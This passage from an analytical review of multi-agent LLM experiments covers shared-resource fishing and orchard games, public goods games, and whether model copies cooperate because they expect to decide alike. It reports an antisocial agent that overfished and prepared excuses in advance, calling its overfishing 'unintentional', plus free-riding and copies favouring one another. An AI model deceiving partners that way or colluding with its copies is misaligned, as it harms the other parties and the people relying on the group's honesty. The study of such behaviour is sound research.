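Most of the damage happens between the second and fourth rows. The 6.3-month average comes from three very different runs, which lasted 3, 4 and 12 months. That is too few runs to reliably estimate the success rate for that mix.

The catches in the last column don't quite agree with the survival times. An average of 24 tons per agent means the group caught 120 tons, but a lake that holds 100 tons can't supply that in one month, so some of the groups with two DeepSeek agents must have fished into a second month, even though the reported survival time is one month. This hardly affects the overall pattern.

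Four agents running GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, did much worse than four running DeepSeek-V3 when they shared the lake with one GPT-4o-mini agent. The GPT-4-Turbo groups survived for 3.7 months on average, and none reached twelve. No one could have predicted this from the single-model results, where GPT-4-Turbo got the best possible score of exactly 120 tons per agent in every run. The outcome therefore depends on how restrained agents respond when someone overfishes, as well as on how many of them there are.

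### What the first month leaves behind

Suppose that in the first month restrained agents take ten tons each and the others take 20, as the two models did in single-model groups. A group with $k$ restrained agents then catches $100 - 10k$ tons and leaves $10k$, which double to $20k$. The table below is calculated from these assumed catches, in tons.

| Restrained agents | Caught in month one | Stock in month two | Catch per agent that holds the stock steady | Catch per agent that refills the lake by month three |
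|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 60 | 80 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 4 | impossible |
| 1 | 90 | 20 | 2 | impossible |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | – | – |

The stock falls by 20 tons for each restrained agent removed, but refilling the lake gets harder much faster. With four restrained agents, the group can refill the lake if each agent takes six tons for one month. With three, each agent can take only two tons. With two, the lake can't refill by month three even if nobody fishes, because 40 tons grow only to 80.

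A group that returns to the normal ten tons each will still destroy the fishery. Starting from 80 tons, it takes 50 and leaves 30, which grow to 60. It then takes another 50 and leaves ten, which grow to 20, and in the fourth month it empties the lake. With three restrained agents, the same catch empties the lake in the third month, and with one or two, in the second.

These numbers are close to the failures that Curvo and colleagues observed. Four GPT-4-Turbo agents that kept taking ten tons each would have lasted four months, and the actual groups averaged 3.7. The two failed runs with three DeepSeek agents lasted three and four months. Always taking ten tons would be ideal if every agent ran the same model but would deplete the resource in a mixed group, which could explain how GPT-4-Turbo went from a perfect score to failing every time. This is an inference from the averages, which other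 sequences of catches could also produce.

### What discussion can repair

The agents first talk after the harm of the first month is done, so they can only agree on what to do with the fish that remain.

Curvo and colleagues quote a conversation from a run with four DeepSeek agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, called Luke. Each DeepSeek agent had caught 10 tons, and Luke had caught 20. When one of them asked why, Luke answered that 20 had seemed a good balance between catching a lot and leaving enough for the future. The DeepSeek agents proposed a limit of 10 tons each, and Luke kept to it the next month.

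But the limit was too high. One of the DeepSeek agents justified it by saying that five catches of ten tons leave 50 tons, which double to 100. That is true for a full lake, but this one held only 80 tons. In the second month, four agents took ten tons each and one took six. Their total was 46 tons, and the lake could replace only 40. The stock would have dropped to 68 tons by the third month. Since every run of this mix lasted the full year, the agents must have cut back further at some point.

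Luke still had to cut back to ten tons, because the lake would have been empty in the third month if he had kept taking 20 while the others took ten. The four DeepSeek agents could in theory have made room for him by taking five tons each, but persuading him to cut back let them keep taking ten.

The group could have fully restored the lake's fish stock with little loss of catch. If each of the five agents takes six tons in the second month and ten tons a month from then on, the group catches 590 tons over the year, only ten fewer than a group that never overfished. If the agents hold the stock at 80 tons instead, they catch 500. The actual groups caught about 480 tons, so they probably kept the stock from collapsing but never fully restored it.

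Talk worked on GPT-4o-mini partly because it was overfishing by mistake. When Curvo and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt stating how much the group could catch before the fish declined, all-GPT-4o-mini groups lasted twelve months instead of one, and each agent caught the full 120 tons. Silverio and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, found that this kind of prompt helps mainly because it contains a number, and that moral appeals without one help less. In a mixed group, an agent that says "ten tons each" may simply be supplying the missing number.

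If so, the sweep measures how many agents can do the arithmetic before the first catch. With the sentence added to the prompt, both single-model groups would last twelve months, and the curve between them would presumably be flat. Newer models may also flatten the curve. All the models in the sweep date from 2024, and Silverio and colleagues found that a more recent model with only 14 billion parameters could sustain the fishery without help from a larger one.

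Piatti and colleagues also found that talking cut overuse by 21% in groups of agents that all ran the same model. About 62% of what the agents said was negotiation. The reduction may not carry over to groups with an agent that overfishes on purpose.

### One agent that means to overfish

Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to four GPT-4o agents and instructed it to care only about its own profit. Across the fishery and two similar scenarios, average survival fell from 9.3 months to 6.6, and the share of runs lasting the full year fell from 53% to 33%. The average catch per agent nearly halved, although part of that drop may only reflect the newcomer's absence in the first three months.

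So the four established agents limited the damage in some runs. In one, the newcomer took a large catch on arrival, then reduced it after the others explained their norm. It had not seen the earlier months, so even this agent may have started out partly unaware of how much the resource could sustain.

*Social Priors* (2026) describes a less persuadable partner, a model trained to be antisocial. It replaced one of five agents that otherwise kept the lake stable. In the first month it caught 30 tons while the others caught ten each. By the calculation above, that leaves the group with 60 tons, as if two agents had made GPT-4o-mini's mistake. For the second month, the agent privately planned to catch 12 tons. That is twice an equal share of what 60 tons can replace, though only two tons above the norm of ten. If the others had taken ten each again, only eight tons would have remained.

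The antisocial agent also prepared excuses before it fished. In one run it described its overfishing as "unintentional and not a pattern", and the lake collapsed a month later. Accidental and deliberate overfishing can look the same in the first month, and the other agents have little time to tell them apart.

How little depends on the size of the excess. Suppose four agents always take ten tons and an outsider always takes $y$. The group leaves $60 - y$ tons in the first month, so the second begins with $120 - 2y$, and after the second catch it has

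$$120 - 2y - (40 + y) = 80 - 3y$$

tons left. This reaches zero when $y$ is about 27, so an outsider that takes more than that empties the lake in the second month. An outsider that takes between about 17 and 27 tons empties it in the third.

*Restitution Over Deterrence*, a 2026 study of a similar fishing game, found the same kind of collapse. One greedy outsider brought the stock to zero within two to three rounds, despite social pressure from the other agents. However, two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, restrained the outsider to some extent through conversation alone.

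Letting the agents vote to sanction one of their number worked much better. If a majority agreed, that agent's catch went straight back into the lake. This rule improved the outcome by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 in four families of models. Ejecting the outsider or returning its catch after a delay worked less well.

GovSim's growth rule suggests why the timing matters. Suppose an outsider catches 30 tons and the other four agents catch ten each, leaving 30 tons in the lake. If the group returns the outsider's catch at once, the fish breed from a stock of 60 tons and the lake refills to 100. If the group returns it a month later, the stock has grown to 60 and the returned fish bring it to 90. If the group ejects the outsider but lets it keep its catch, the stock reaches only 60. The gaps widen if the outsider takes more, because an empty lake doesn't regrow.

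Restitution also doesn't depend on changing the outsider's mind, because returning the catch repairs the stock even if the outsider tries again every month. Punishment in a public goods game is meant to make free-riders contribute more next time, but Bin Tareaf found that it often had the opposite effect on language models.

Restrained agents can outvote outsiders only if they make up at least three of the group's five agents. A majority of overfishing agents could use the same rule against anyone who objected. The study's result concerns a single outsider, so it supports the rule only where restrained agents are a clear majority. Discussion also had the best chance of working in DeepSeek groups with such a majority.

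### Cleaning a river and sparing an orchard

One cooperative agent can do far more good when the task is to supply something. In the river game of *OpenSocialJax*, for example, the lone Claude Opus 5.5 agent helped a team of five different models by cleaning. It collected far fewer apples than Claude agents did in an all-Claude team, while the agents that cleaned least gained the most.

The same five models also shared an orchard, where cooperation means leaving apples on the trees. An empty tree grows a new apple only while other apples hang nearby, and it grows one much faster when there are several nearby than when there are one or two. A patch that the agents strip bare produces nothing more in that trial, except that apples that rot grow back on their own. A trial lasts up to 400 steps, and each team plays five trials on each of three maps. Each agent keeps notes from one trial to the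 next, but the agents can't talk to each other.

No single-model team kept its orchard alive for a full trial. Claude teams came closest and scored the most points. The table shows the scores for the five models that later shared an orchard. An apple's points depend on its colour and ripeness, so the last column estimates how many apples each agent ate by dividing the score by the points per apple.

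| Model in all five seats | Points per agent | Points per apple | Apples per agent (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 16.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10.2 | 0.73 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.9 | 0.62 | 14.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 0.63 | 13.7 |

Even in these teams, each Claude agent gained only about two extra apples from restraint. At least half of its lead came from picking apples at the stage when they were worth the most.

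In the mixed team, the orchard died about as early as it did in teams of the other four models, and Claude's score fell to their level. After a trial or two, Claude wrote in its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others." It still picked apples at their best stage but stopped leaving any to regrow. It presumably still earned more per apple than the other models, so it must have ended up with fewer apples. Agents can also fire a beam that sends another agent back to its starting point for a while. Claude tried this on the worst offender, without success.

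When one agent cleans a patch of river, the others can't easily undo the benefit, because the patch stays clean for a while whatever they do. Sparing an apple in the orchard only leaves more for the other agents to choose from, and the next one can eat it.

Restrained agents can also offset only so much overfishing, because the most any of them can do is stop fishing. The GovSim lake can replace 50 tons when full. If two of the five agents each take 20 tons a month and won't change, the other three can save the lake by sharing the remaining ten tons, which leaves each of them a third of a normal catch. If three agents each take 20 tons, the lake declines even if the other two catch nothing. At those catches, at least three of the five agents must be restrained. If a single agent takes more than 50 tons, no number of restrained partners is enough.

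The river game and the orchard also differ in their incentives. *OpenSocialJax* put GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, in all five seats and told between zero and five of the agents to care about the whole group and the rest to care only about their own score. In the river game, a lone cooperator earned more than a selfish agent did in an entirely selfish team, because apples grow only if somebody cleans. In the orchard, a selfish agent earned more than a cooperator facing the same partners, however many of those partners cooperated. A selfish agent may therefore have a reason to be the first to clean the river, but no reason to be the first to hold back in the orchard.

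A ton of fish left in the half-empty lake grows to two tons after one month, four after two and eight after three. If the agent that left it can expect to catch a fifth of those fish, its share is 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.6 tons. By this rough estimate, holding back increases a selfish agent's catch only if the others leave the extra fish alone for three months, which never happens when the other four agents catch everything they can.

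Agents can drift into different roles even when they have the same instructions. In one team of GPT-6 Luna agents in the river game, one agent ate 39 apples in a trial without doing any cleaning, while another cleared 49 cells of waste and ate nothing. The number of agents effectively sharing the work fell over the trials in nearly every model's teams. Teams running Claude or Gemma 4, a Google model, still cleaned about as much as before, so their agents seem to have divided the labour. Teams running GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less, which looks more like free-riding.

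Even teams of five Claude agents lost some of their restraint, too. Their orchards lasted longest in the second trial, and from the third trial on, nearly every agent concluded in its notes that saving apples wasn't worthwhile because the others would eat them. DeepSeek-V3 agents stayed restrained in the fishery, where they could talk and everyone saw every catch. In the orchard, agents see only what happens nearby, and whoever reaches an apple first gets it. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to say which of these differences matters most.

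Apart from the incentives, the models may also find supplying easier than restraint. Curvo and colleagues turned the fishery into a game in which housemates must take out enough rubbish each month to keep the house liveable, a structure they describe as mathematically equivalent to the fishery's. All-GPT-4o-mini groups, which had emptied the lake in the first month, kept the house liveable for all twelve months, as did most of the other models that had failed at fishing. Curvo and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion, a tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. The agents also discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery, so familiarity with household chores could be part of the explanation. The researchers did not mix models in this game, so it is unknown whether fewer than four housemates who do their share could make up for one who does not.

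## Do instances contribute more because they know they run the same model?

In the experiments that replaced one model with another seat by seat, nobody told the agents which models the others ran. An agent that knew it was playing with copies of itself might have an extra reason to contribute, because the copies will probably make the same decision it does. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a good reason, and language models respond to it in very different ways. If agents act on it, the curve relating contributions to the model's share should change shape. Agents running the same model would contribute nothing until their group reached a certain size, and then contribute everything.

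### Should an agent count on its copies?

In the doubled-pot game, each of four instances of one model earns 50 points more by keeping its money than by giving it, whatever the other three do. But if all four always make the same choice, an agent can expect 200 points from giving and 100 from keeping, so even a selfish agent should give.

Evidential decision theory treats the problem this way. It recommends the action with the best expected result *given that you take it*, including what the action reveals about other people's choices. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called a similar idea superrationality. Kundu and colleagues note that it has long looked like a philosophical curiosity, because two people rarely decide in lockstep. Two software agents, however, may run the same decision-making module.

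For exact copies, the argument doesn't need a statistical link between their choices. Four copies that receive the same input and use no randomness are four runs of one calculation. One can't choose differently while the other three stay the same, just as two identical calculators can't give different answers to 2 + 2. On this view, a copy that reasons "I gain 50 points whatever the others do" is comparing outcomes that can't both happen.

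Causal decision theorists reply that an agent should judge an action by what it causes. All four agents choose at the same time, so none of them can change what the others do. Their choices match because training gave them the same weights. One question in a test set that Kundu and colleagues used describes a gene that causes both heart attacks and late rising. Tending to sleep late is evidence of a higher risk of heart attack, but setting an alarm doesn't reduce that risk. Similarly, an agent's choice to contribute may be evidence that the other copies will contribute, but it doesn't cause them to, and the agent loses 50 points by contributing.

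Evidential reasoners end up with twice as many points in this group. Causal theorists can agree that it is better to belong to such a group and still object that any one member would have earned 50 points more by keeping its money. They can also recommend building agents that contribute, since a developer who writes one prompt for all four causes all four to act on it. They deny only that a selfish agent has a reason to contribute once it is running.

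Randomness in the agents' choices complicates the evidential case for contributing. An o1 agent that knew its model gave 20% of the time in Li and Shirado's one-shot game would learn nothing about the others from its own choice, because each of them would give at that rate whatever it chose. If an agent doesn't know its model's rate but thinks the model either always gives on this prompt or never does, it can infer the others' choices from its own. An evidential theorist could answer that each agent chooses its probability of giving, and that copies reasoning alike will settle on the same probability.

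### How much similarity is enough?

Real instances fall somewhere between strangers and exact copies. Kundu and colleagues cover the whole range with what they call a similarity equilibrium. Everyone in the group starts with the same plan $s$. Agent $i$ considers switching to another plan $s'$ and assigns a probability $b_{ij}$, the similarity value, to agent $j$ making the same switch. If $j$ doesn't switch, it sticks with $s$. The plan is an equilibrium if no switch would raise any agent's expected payoff:

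$$u_i(s,\dots,s) \;\ge\; u_i(s', \sigma_{-i}), \qquad \sigma_j = b_{ij}\,s' + (1-b_{ij})\,s$$

Here $\sigma_{-i}$ lists what agent $i$ expects from each other agent. When every similarity value is 0, the definition reduces to the standard Nash equilibrium, in which each agent takes the others' behaviour as fixed. When every value is 1, the agents can only switch together, so the equilibria are the shared plans that give the highest payoff when everyone follows them.

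In a linear public goods game, suppose everyone gives and one agent considers keeping a unit. It gains that unit. It loses $m$ because its own contribution is missing, and it expects to lose another $m\,b_{ij}$ for each agent that might do the same. Full contribution is therefore stable when

$$m\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \neq i} b_{ij}\Bigr) \ge 1 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

If the inequality is reversed for every agent, it is stable for nobody to give. When all the similarity values are equal, a single threshold for $b$ separates the two cases. With a doubled pot, the threshold is one third for four players, 0.4 for six and just under 0.5 for a hundred. Group size matters little because, in a larger group, each contribution returns less to any one member but there are more copies to count on. In Shi and colleagues' five-player game, where each token returned only 0.3 tokens, the threshold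 is 0.58.

An evidential reasoner can use the correlation $\rho$ between agents' choices in place of $b$. If two agents give equally often on average, the probability that one gives is exactly $\rho$ higher when the other gives than when the other keeps. Four instances need a correlation of one third. If they knew nothing more about how their model responds to their prompt, the correlation of 0.11 from an earlier example would be well below that.

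Group size matters more when the group has to reach a target. In the simplified six-player game at a 90% risk, where each player pays 20 units or nothing, a group can settle into nobody paying. If one agent then decides to pay, the group reaches the target only if all five others do the same, which has a probability of $b^5$. The agent's expected payoff is $2 + 18b^5$ units if it pays and 4 if it doesn't, so similarity gives it a reason to pay only when $b$ is at least about 0.64.

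Kundu and colleagues use the concept to describe how language models behave and take no position on how a rational agent should behave. A causal decision theorist who regards the similarity values as mere correlations would defect at any value.

### What would a bloc of copies do?

The equilibrium assumes that everyone follows the same plan, so it doesn't directly cover a mixed group. The following extension is not in the paper. Suppose a bloc has $k$ members, and each assigns a similarity value of $b$ to the other members and 0 to everyone else. A member then has $k-1$ agents to count on, and giving pays when

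$$m\bigl(1 + (k-1)\,b\bigr) \ge 1$$

The left-hand side is the return a member expects on each unit it gives. The table shows this return for six players and a doubled pot.

| Bloc size | b = 1 | b = 0.8 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.17 |

The bloc needs three members when $b$ is 1, four when it is 0.8 and five when it is 0.5. Members of the three-agent and five-agent blocs only break even, so each of these blocs would need one more agent for its members to gain. If $b$ is below 0.4, even a group of only copies has no reason to contribute.

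Average contributions should therefore jump once the bloc is large enough. With $b$ at 0.8, a bloc of three gives nothing, but a bloc of four gives everything, which raises the group average from zero to 67% of the endowment. Each further instance adds 17 percentage points. The outsiders keep their endowments and still share the pot, since they have no copies that would contribute along with them.

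Conditional contribution takes several rounds to make the relationship between the model's share and contributions nonlinear, whereas agents that know they are copies could contribute much more in the first round, even if the game has only one.

Outsiders may also form a bloc. If six seats are split between two models, instances of both reason this way, and $b$ is 0.8, the larger bloc contributes whenever it has at least four members. In an even split, neither bloc is large enough and nobody contributes. Each model contributes everything when it fills all six seats, so the additive benchmark is 100% at every split, but actual contributions would fall to 67% at four to two and to zero at three to three. An experiment that tested only uneven splits would miss the drop to zero.

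The gap in contributions disappears if instances of different models treat each other as somewhat similar. In the even split, a similarity value of 0.14 between them is enough to make everyone contribute. At 0.4, a lone instance contributes too, and the share of either model no longer affects contributions.

Models may well rate one another as that similar. Kundu and colleagues had five models judge one another's answers and reasoning on four sets of test questions, and every similarity score was at least 62%. On one set, a very hard exam, the models' actual answers agreed much less often than those judgments suggested. If agents treated such scores as similarity values, they would behave as if the whole group were one bloc, even when no two of them ran the same model.

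### Telling agents how similar they are

Kundu and colleagues tested whether models reason this way by giving nine of them a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and telling them to maximise their own points. The prompt stated how similar the other agent's decision-making was to theirs, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Each model answered ten times at each similarity score. The scores did not describe any real partner, so the experiment varied only what the models were told.

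Six of the nine models never cooperated at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They first reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, while the formula puts the switch at 50%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated, and GPT-4o mixed its choices at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores.

There is good evidence that some of these models were calculating their payoffs. When the researchers raised the benefit of cooperating, which moved the predicted switch to 20% and then to 10%, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 reached nearly full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%. More reasoning made Gemini's switch sharper and brought it to 50%. The models usually explained their choices by their own payoff and rarely by the group's.

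Not all the models interpreted the score the same way. In one answer at 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an expected payoff of 1.6 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. Those numbers fit the assumption that a partner who doesn't make the same choice makes the opposite one, in which case cooperating has the higher expected payoff only above 75%. In the similarity equilibrium, such a partner keeps to its original plan, which here is to defect. At 100%, GPT-5.4 mini accepted that the two players would reason alike and concluded that both would therefore defect.

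Cooperation was much harder to achieve in a three-player public goods game, where each player had one unit to give or keep and the multiplier was 1.5. Of the five models that Kundu and colleagues tested, only Gemini contributed at high rates, and it did so at scores of 60% and above. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, with Gemma contributing only at a score of 100%, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

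The formula doesn't predict this drop, because its threshold is 50% in both games. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the models struggle because, at a score of 50%, both co-players would follow an agent's lead only a quarter of the time. But exactly one would follow half of the time, which also helps. A contributor ends up with 1.5 units if both follow, 1 if one does and 0.5 if neither does, so it averages 1 unit, the same as if nobody gave.

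The suggestion also can't explain the results at 100%, where the agents have no probabilities to calculate. If all three choose alike, each gets 1.5 units when they give and 1 when they keep. DeepSeek and Gemma always cooperated at that score with one partner, but usually kept their unit with two. Perhaps a three-player game looks more like a textbook public goods problem, whose standard answer is to free-ride. This is a guess, and with only ten answers per score, some of the difference may be noise. If these models behaved the same way in a real group, even a bloc of perfectly similar agents would often fail to contribute.

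Some of the effect in the two-player game seems to come from the word "similar". When the prompt gave the same information as a percentage *different*, Gemma cooperated only at 0% different and Claude never cooperated. Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that came from random coin tosses and die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly disregarded these random scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

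### Telling agents that they are playing themselves

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a repeated public goods game and a simpler message. In the part most relevant to single-model groups, four instances of one model played 20 rounds, each with 10 points per round. The prompt described the other players as AI agents in half of the games, and identified them as copies by giving the name of the agents' own model in the other half. The researchers ran 50 games for each combination of model, message and goal.

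The table shows how contributions changed when the agents learned that they were running the same model. The columns group games by the goal in the prompt, which was to prioritise mutual benefit, to maximise the agent's own points, or not specified.

| Model | Mutual benefit | No goal | Own points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Up to 2.5 points more | More in the first half | Unclear |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Up to 1.5 points more | No significant change | Less after round 5 |
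| GPT-4o | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Qwen3-235B | More in the first 5 rounds | No significant change | Up to 2.5 points more |

Long and Teplica count seven of the twelve differences as significant. For Claude agents with a selfish goal, they report no significant difference in their results section but higher contributions in their conclusion.

Knowing about the copies therefore tends to raise contributions, but the pattern doesn't fit evidential reasoning very well. That reasoning should matter most to selfish agents, which otherwise have the least reason to give. Among selfish agents, only Qwen3 clearly gave more, and Llama gave less. The increases were more common among agents that were told to help the group. Those agents may instead have trusted their copies to have the same goal.

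The repeated rounds make the cause harder to identify. An agent might give more to copies because it expects them to give more in return later, a reason that causal decision theory would also accept. And if all four agents give a little more in the first round, conditional contribution could sustain the difference even if they don't consider again that they are playing with copies. The design also lacks groups whose prompts name a *different* model, so part of the effect could come from seeing any model's name.

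In their two-player games, Long and Teplica told each agent that it was playing itself when it was actually playing another model. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. Each contributed point returned 0.8 points to each player, so a similarity value of only 0.25 would have justified contributing. The false label raised average contributions by 3.0 points for GPT-4o and 3.3 for Claude when both players had a selfish goal, but lowered them by 2.3 and 0.4 points, respectively, when both had a cooperative goal.

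Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers reworded the prompt, stopped asking for reasons and stopped repeating the other player's name every round. The two selfish increases shrank to 0.1 and 0.5 points. In the first version, Claude sometimes treated the repetition as a hint, and in one game its response included a complaint about a seventh reminder. The repeated reminders may have contributed as much to the large effects as Claude's belief about who its opponent was.

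When told they were playing with copies of themselves, the cooperative agents gave less in these games but the same amount or more in the groups of four. The two designs differed in the number of players, whether the agents were told the truth, and how their partners actually behaved, so it is impossible to tell which of these caused the different results.

### Shared name or shared reasoning?

If copies cooperate because they expect to decide alike, the model's name shouldn't matter once they have that expectation. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) tested this in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, with seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions. When agents expected the other player's choices to match their own, they cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy. Za, Panos and Čuhel conclude that apparent self-recognition works through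 the expected match, not through identity. The similarity equilibrium rests on the same idea, since $b$ describes how agents decide, not what they are called.

It is uncertain whether the newest models think this way. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models were more favourable to evidential reasoning. But *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) points the other way for GPT-5.6 Sol. It offered Sol trades with counterparties described in various ways. Under most descriptions, Sol accepted one of these trades less than half of the time, but it accepted at high rates when the counterparty was a "continuation" of itself or a model with different weights and similar capabilities. The paper suggests that when Sol cooperates with copies, its reason is not that it can predict them. These were trades, not public goods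 games, so the results only hint at what Sol would do in a bloc.

Agents also need to be told which model they run. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) asked models from four families which family they belonged to. Without a label in the prompt, they named the right family in 35% of 80 answers. With a false label, they repeated it in 78% of 240 answers and named the true family in 11%. So an agent's beliefs about how many others run its model are likely to follow the prompt rather than the true share. Instances of one model won't act on this reasoning if they don't know they run the same model, and agents running different models might act on it if their prompts said they were copies.

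Similar models may still cooperate more without being told they are similar. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) compared how 23 open-weight models represent the same texts internally, then had all 276 possible pairs play several games, including a two-player public goods game. Pairs with more similar representations cooperated more. After each round of the public goods game, the players saw each other's choice and reasoning, so they may have noticed that they were similar or understood each other better.

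An experiment can separate the effect of being copies from the effect of knowing it only if it varies both the real share of agents running one model and what the agents are told about that share. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* comes close to this design. It put twelve agents from four model families into balanced or unbalanced groups and gave them true labels, shuffled labels or none. But its games, Exclusion and Leader Election, were not public goods games, and two kinds of group are too few to show how behavior changes as the share rises.

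*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) ran single-model groups and six mixed groups, each with one agent from each of five model families, out of six in total. It then repeated the mixed groups with every model's name visible, so the agents could see that they had no copies in their group. Another group had four Claude agents and one Qwen agent, but the researchers didn't repeat it with names visible.

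No study found so far varies both the real share of agents running one model and the share the agents are told, in a public goods game with more than two players. Li and Shirado's agents and Huynh and colleagues' agents played at every share but didn't know what the share was, while Long and Teplica's groups consisted entirely of copies. Nobody has yet tested whether agents who know how many copies of their model are in the group start to contribute when one more is added.

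## Which model earns more in a mixed group, and which one spreads?

When GPT-4o and o1 agents shared a group, the o1 agents tended to earn more at first, but all-GPT-4o groups gained about five times as much as all-o1 groups. If many users switch to whichever model seems to earn more, o1's share will grow when they compare agents within one group, and GPT-4o's will grow when they compare whole groups.

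### Two rankings from the same games

In a linear public goods game, a member that contributes 30 points less than a groupmate ends the round 30 points ahead of it. Huynh and colleagues prove that much the same holds in the target game. The expected payoffs of two players in the same group differ by

$$u_i - u_j = c\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the group reaches the target} \\ 1-p & \text{if it misses} \end{cases}$$

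because both players face the same lottery. Unless a missed target is certain to cost everyone everything, the lower contributor earns more whether the group succeeds or fails. (Punishments and rewards can overturn this.)

The rule does not cover agents in different groups. For example, eight agents might play the doubled-pot game in groups of four, where three instances of A always contribute their 100 points and five instances of B always keep theirs.

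| Grouping | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| Three A with one B; four B | 150 | 130 |
| Two A with two B; one A with three B | 83 | 170 |

In the first grouping, the B instance grouped with three contributors earns 250 points, more than any other agent. The other four B instances earn 100 each, so B's average is lower than A's.

The ranking depends on how much more often contributors meet each other than free-riders meet contributors. Let $r$ be the chance that a contributor's groupmate is a contributor, minus the chance that a free-rider's groupmate is one. Contributors earn more on average when

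$$m\,\bigl(1 + (N-1)\,r\bigr) > 1$$

This is the condition for cooperation among copies, with $r$ in place of the similarity value $b$. In the doubled-pot game, $r$ therefore has to exceed one third.

Random grouping makes $r$ slightly negative, because an agent can't be its own groupmate. If $M$ agents split at random into groups of $N$, a free-rider's average lead over a contributor, per unit withheld, is

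$$1 - m\,\frac{M-N}{M-1}$$

In the doubled-pot game, that is a lead of 100 points if the population is a single group, 71 points with eight agents, and close to 50 in a very large population. The lead never disappears, however large the population, so random grouping can't make unconditional contributors spread in a linear game. In a game with a target, one missing contribution can change what everyone in the group earns, and the size of the population can reverse which model earns more.

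### From payoffs to takeovers

Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their target game to calculate which of the five models would spread if users copied higher earners. The calculation's five steps are easiest to follow with Gemini and Qwen as the example.

They began with each model's average payoff at every seat count, using 10 games for each mix and risk level and 20 for each single-model group.

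| Qwen seats | Gemini, 10% risk | Qwen, 10% risk | Gemini, 90% risk | Qwen, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | – | 20.0 | – |
| 1 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 18.0 | 19.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 18.2 | 19.5 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 18.1 | 19.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 18.0 | 19.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 6 | – | 19.5 | – | 2.2 |

At a 90% risk, a lone Qwen agent earns slightly more than its five Gemini groupmates. It also earns 10.5 units less than a sixth Gemini agent would have earned in the same seat. By skipping the last payment it hurts itself badly and its groupmates a little more. (With three seats each, Gemini comes out just ahead, probably because the Qwen agents paid more than usual in the one game that reached the target.)

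The second step places these payoffs in a population whose members form random groups of six. Suppose one agent runs Qwen and all the others run Gemini. The Qwen agent earns 9.5 units on average, whatever the population's size. What the average Gemini agent earns depends on how likely it is to share a group with Qwen:

- With six agents, every Gemini agent shares its group and earns 9.2.
- With seven, each Gemini agent avoids it one time in six, and averages $\tfrac{5}{6}\times 9.2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\times 20 = 11.0$.
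- With 30, only five of the 29 Gemini agents share its group at any time, and the average is 18.1.

Adding a seventh agent is therefore enough to put the Qwen agent behind.

In the third step, a randomly chosen agent looks at another and copies its model with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the other agent's average payoff minus its own. Equal payoffs give a 50% chance of copying, and a lead of one unit gives 73%. With six agents, a Gemini agent that looks at the Qwen agent copies it 59% of the time. With 30, it does so about once in 5,500 comparisons.

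The fourth step follows this copying until the newcomer's model has either taken over or vanished. If $\Delta_i$ is the newcomer's lead when $i$ agents run its model, its chance of taking over a population of $M$ is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{M-1} e^{-(\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_j)}}$$

A single Qwen agent takes over a group of six 26% of the time when the risk is 90%. If the two models always earned the same, its chance would be $1/M$ in a group of $M$ agents, or 17% for a group of six. In a population of 30, a single Qwen agent's chance of taking over is effectively zero.

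Huynh and colleagues assume that new models arrive so rarely that each takeover attempt ends before the next begins. This assumption rules out lasting mixtures, so the population almost always runs a single model. A model's long-run weight is the fraction of time the whole population runs it.

### Which model wins

The next table shows the main long-run weights, the success rate they imply and the average payoff. The last two columns show the results if someone picked one of the five models at random.

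| Agents | Risk | Long-run weights | Target reached | Payoff | Target reached, random model | Payoff, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | Qwen 89%, Luna 9% | 9% | 19.5 | 76% | 17.0 |
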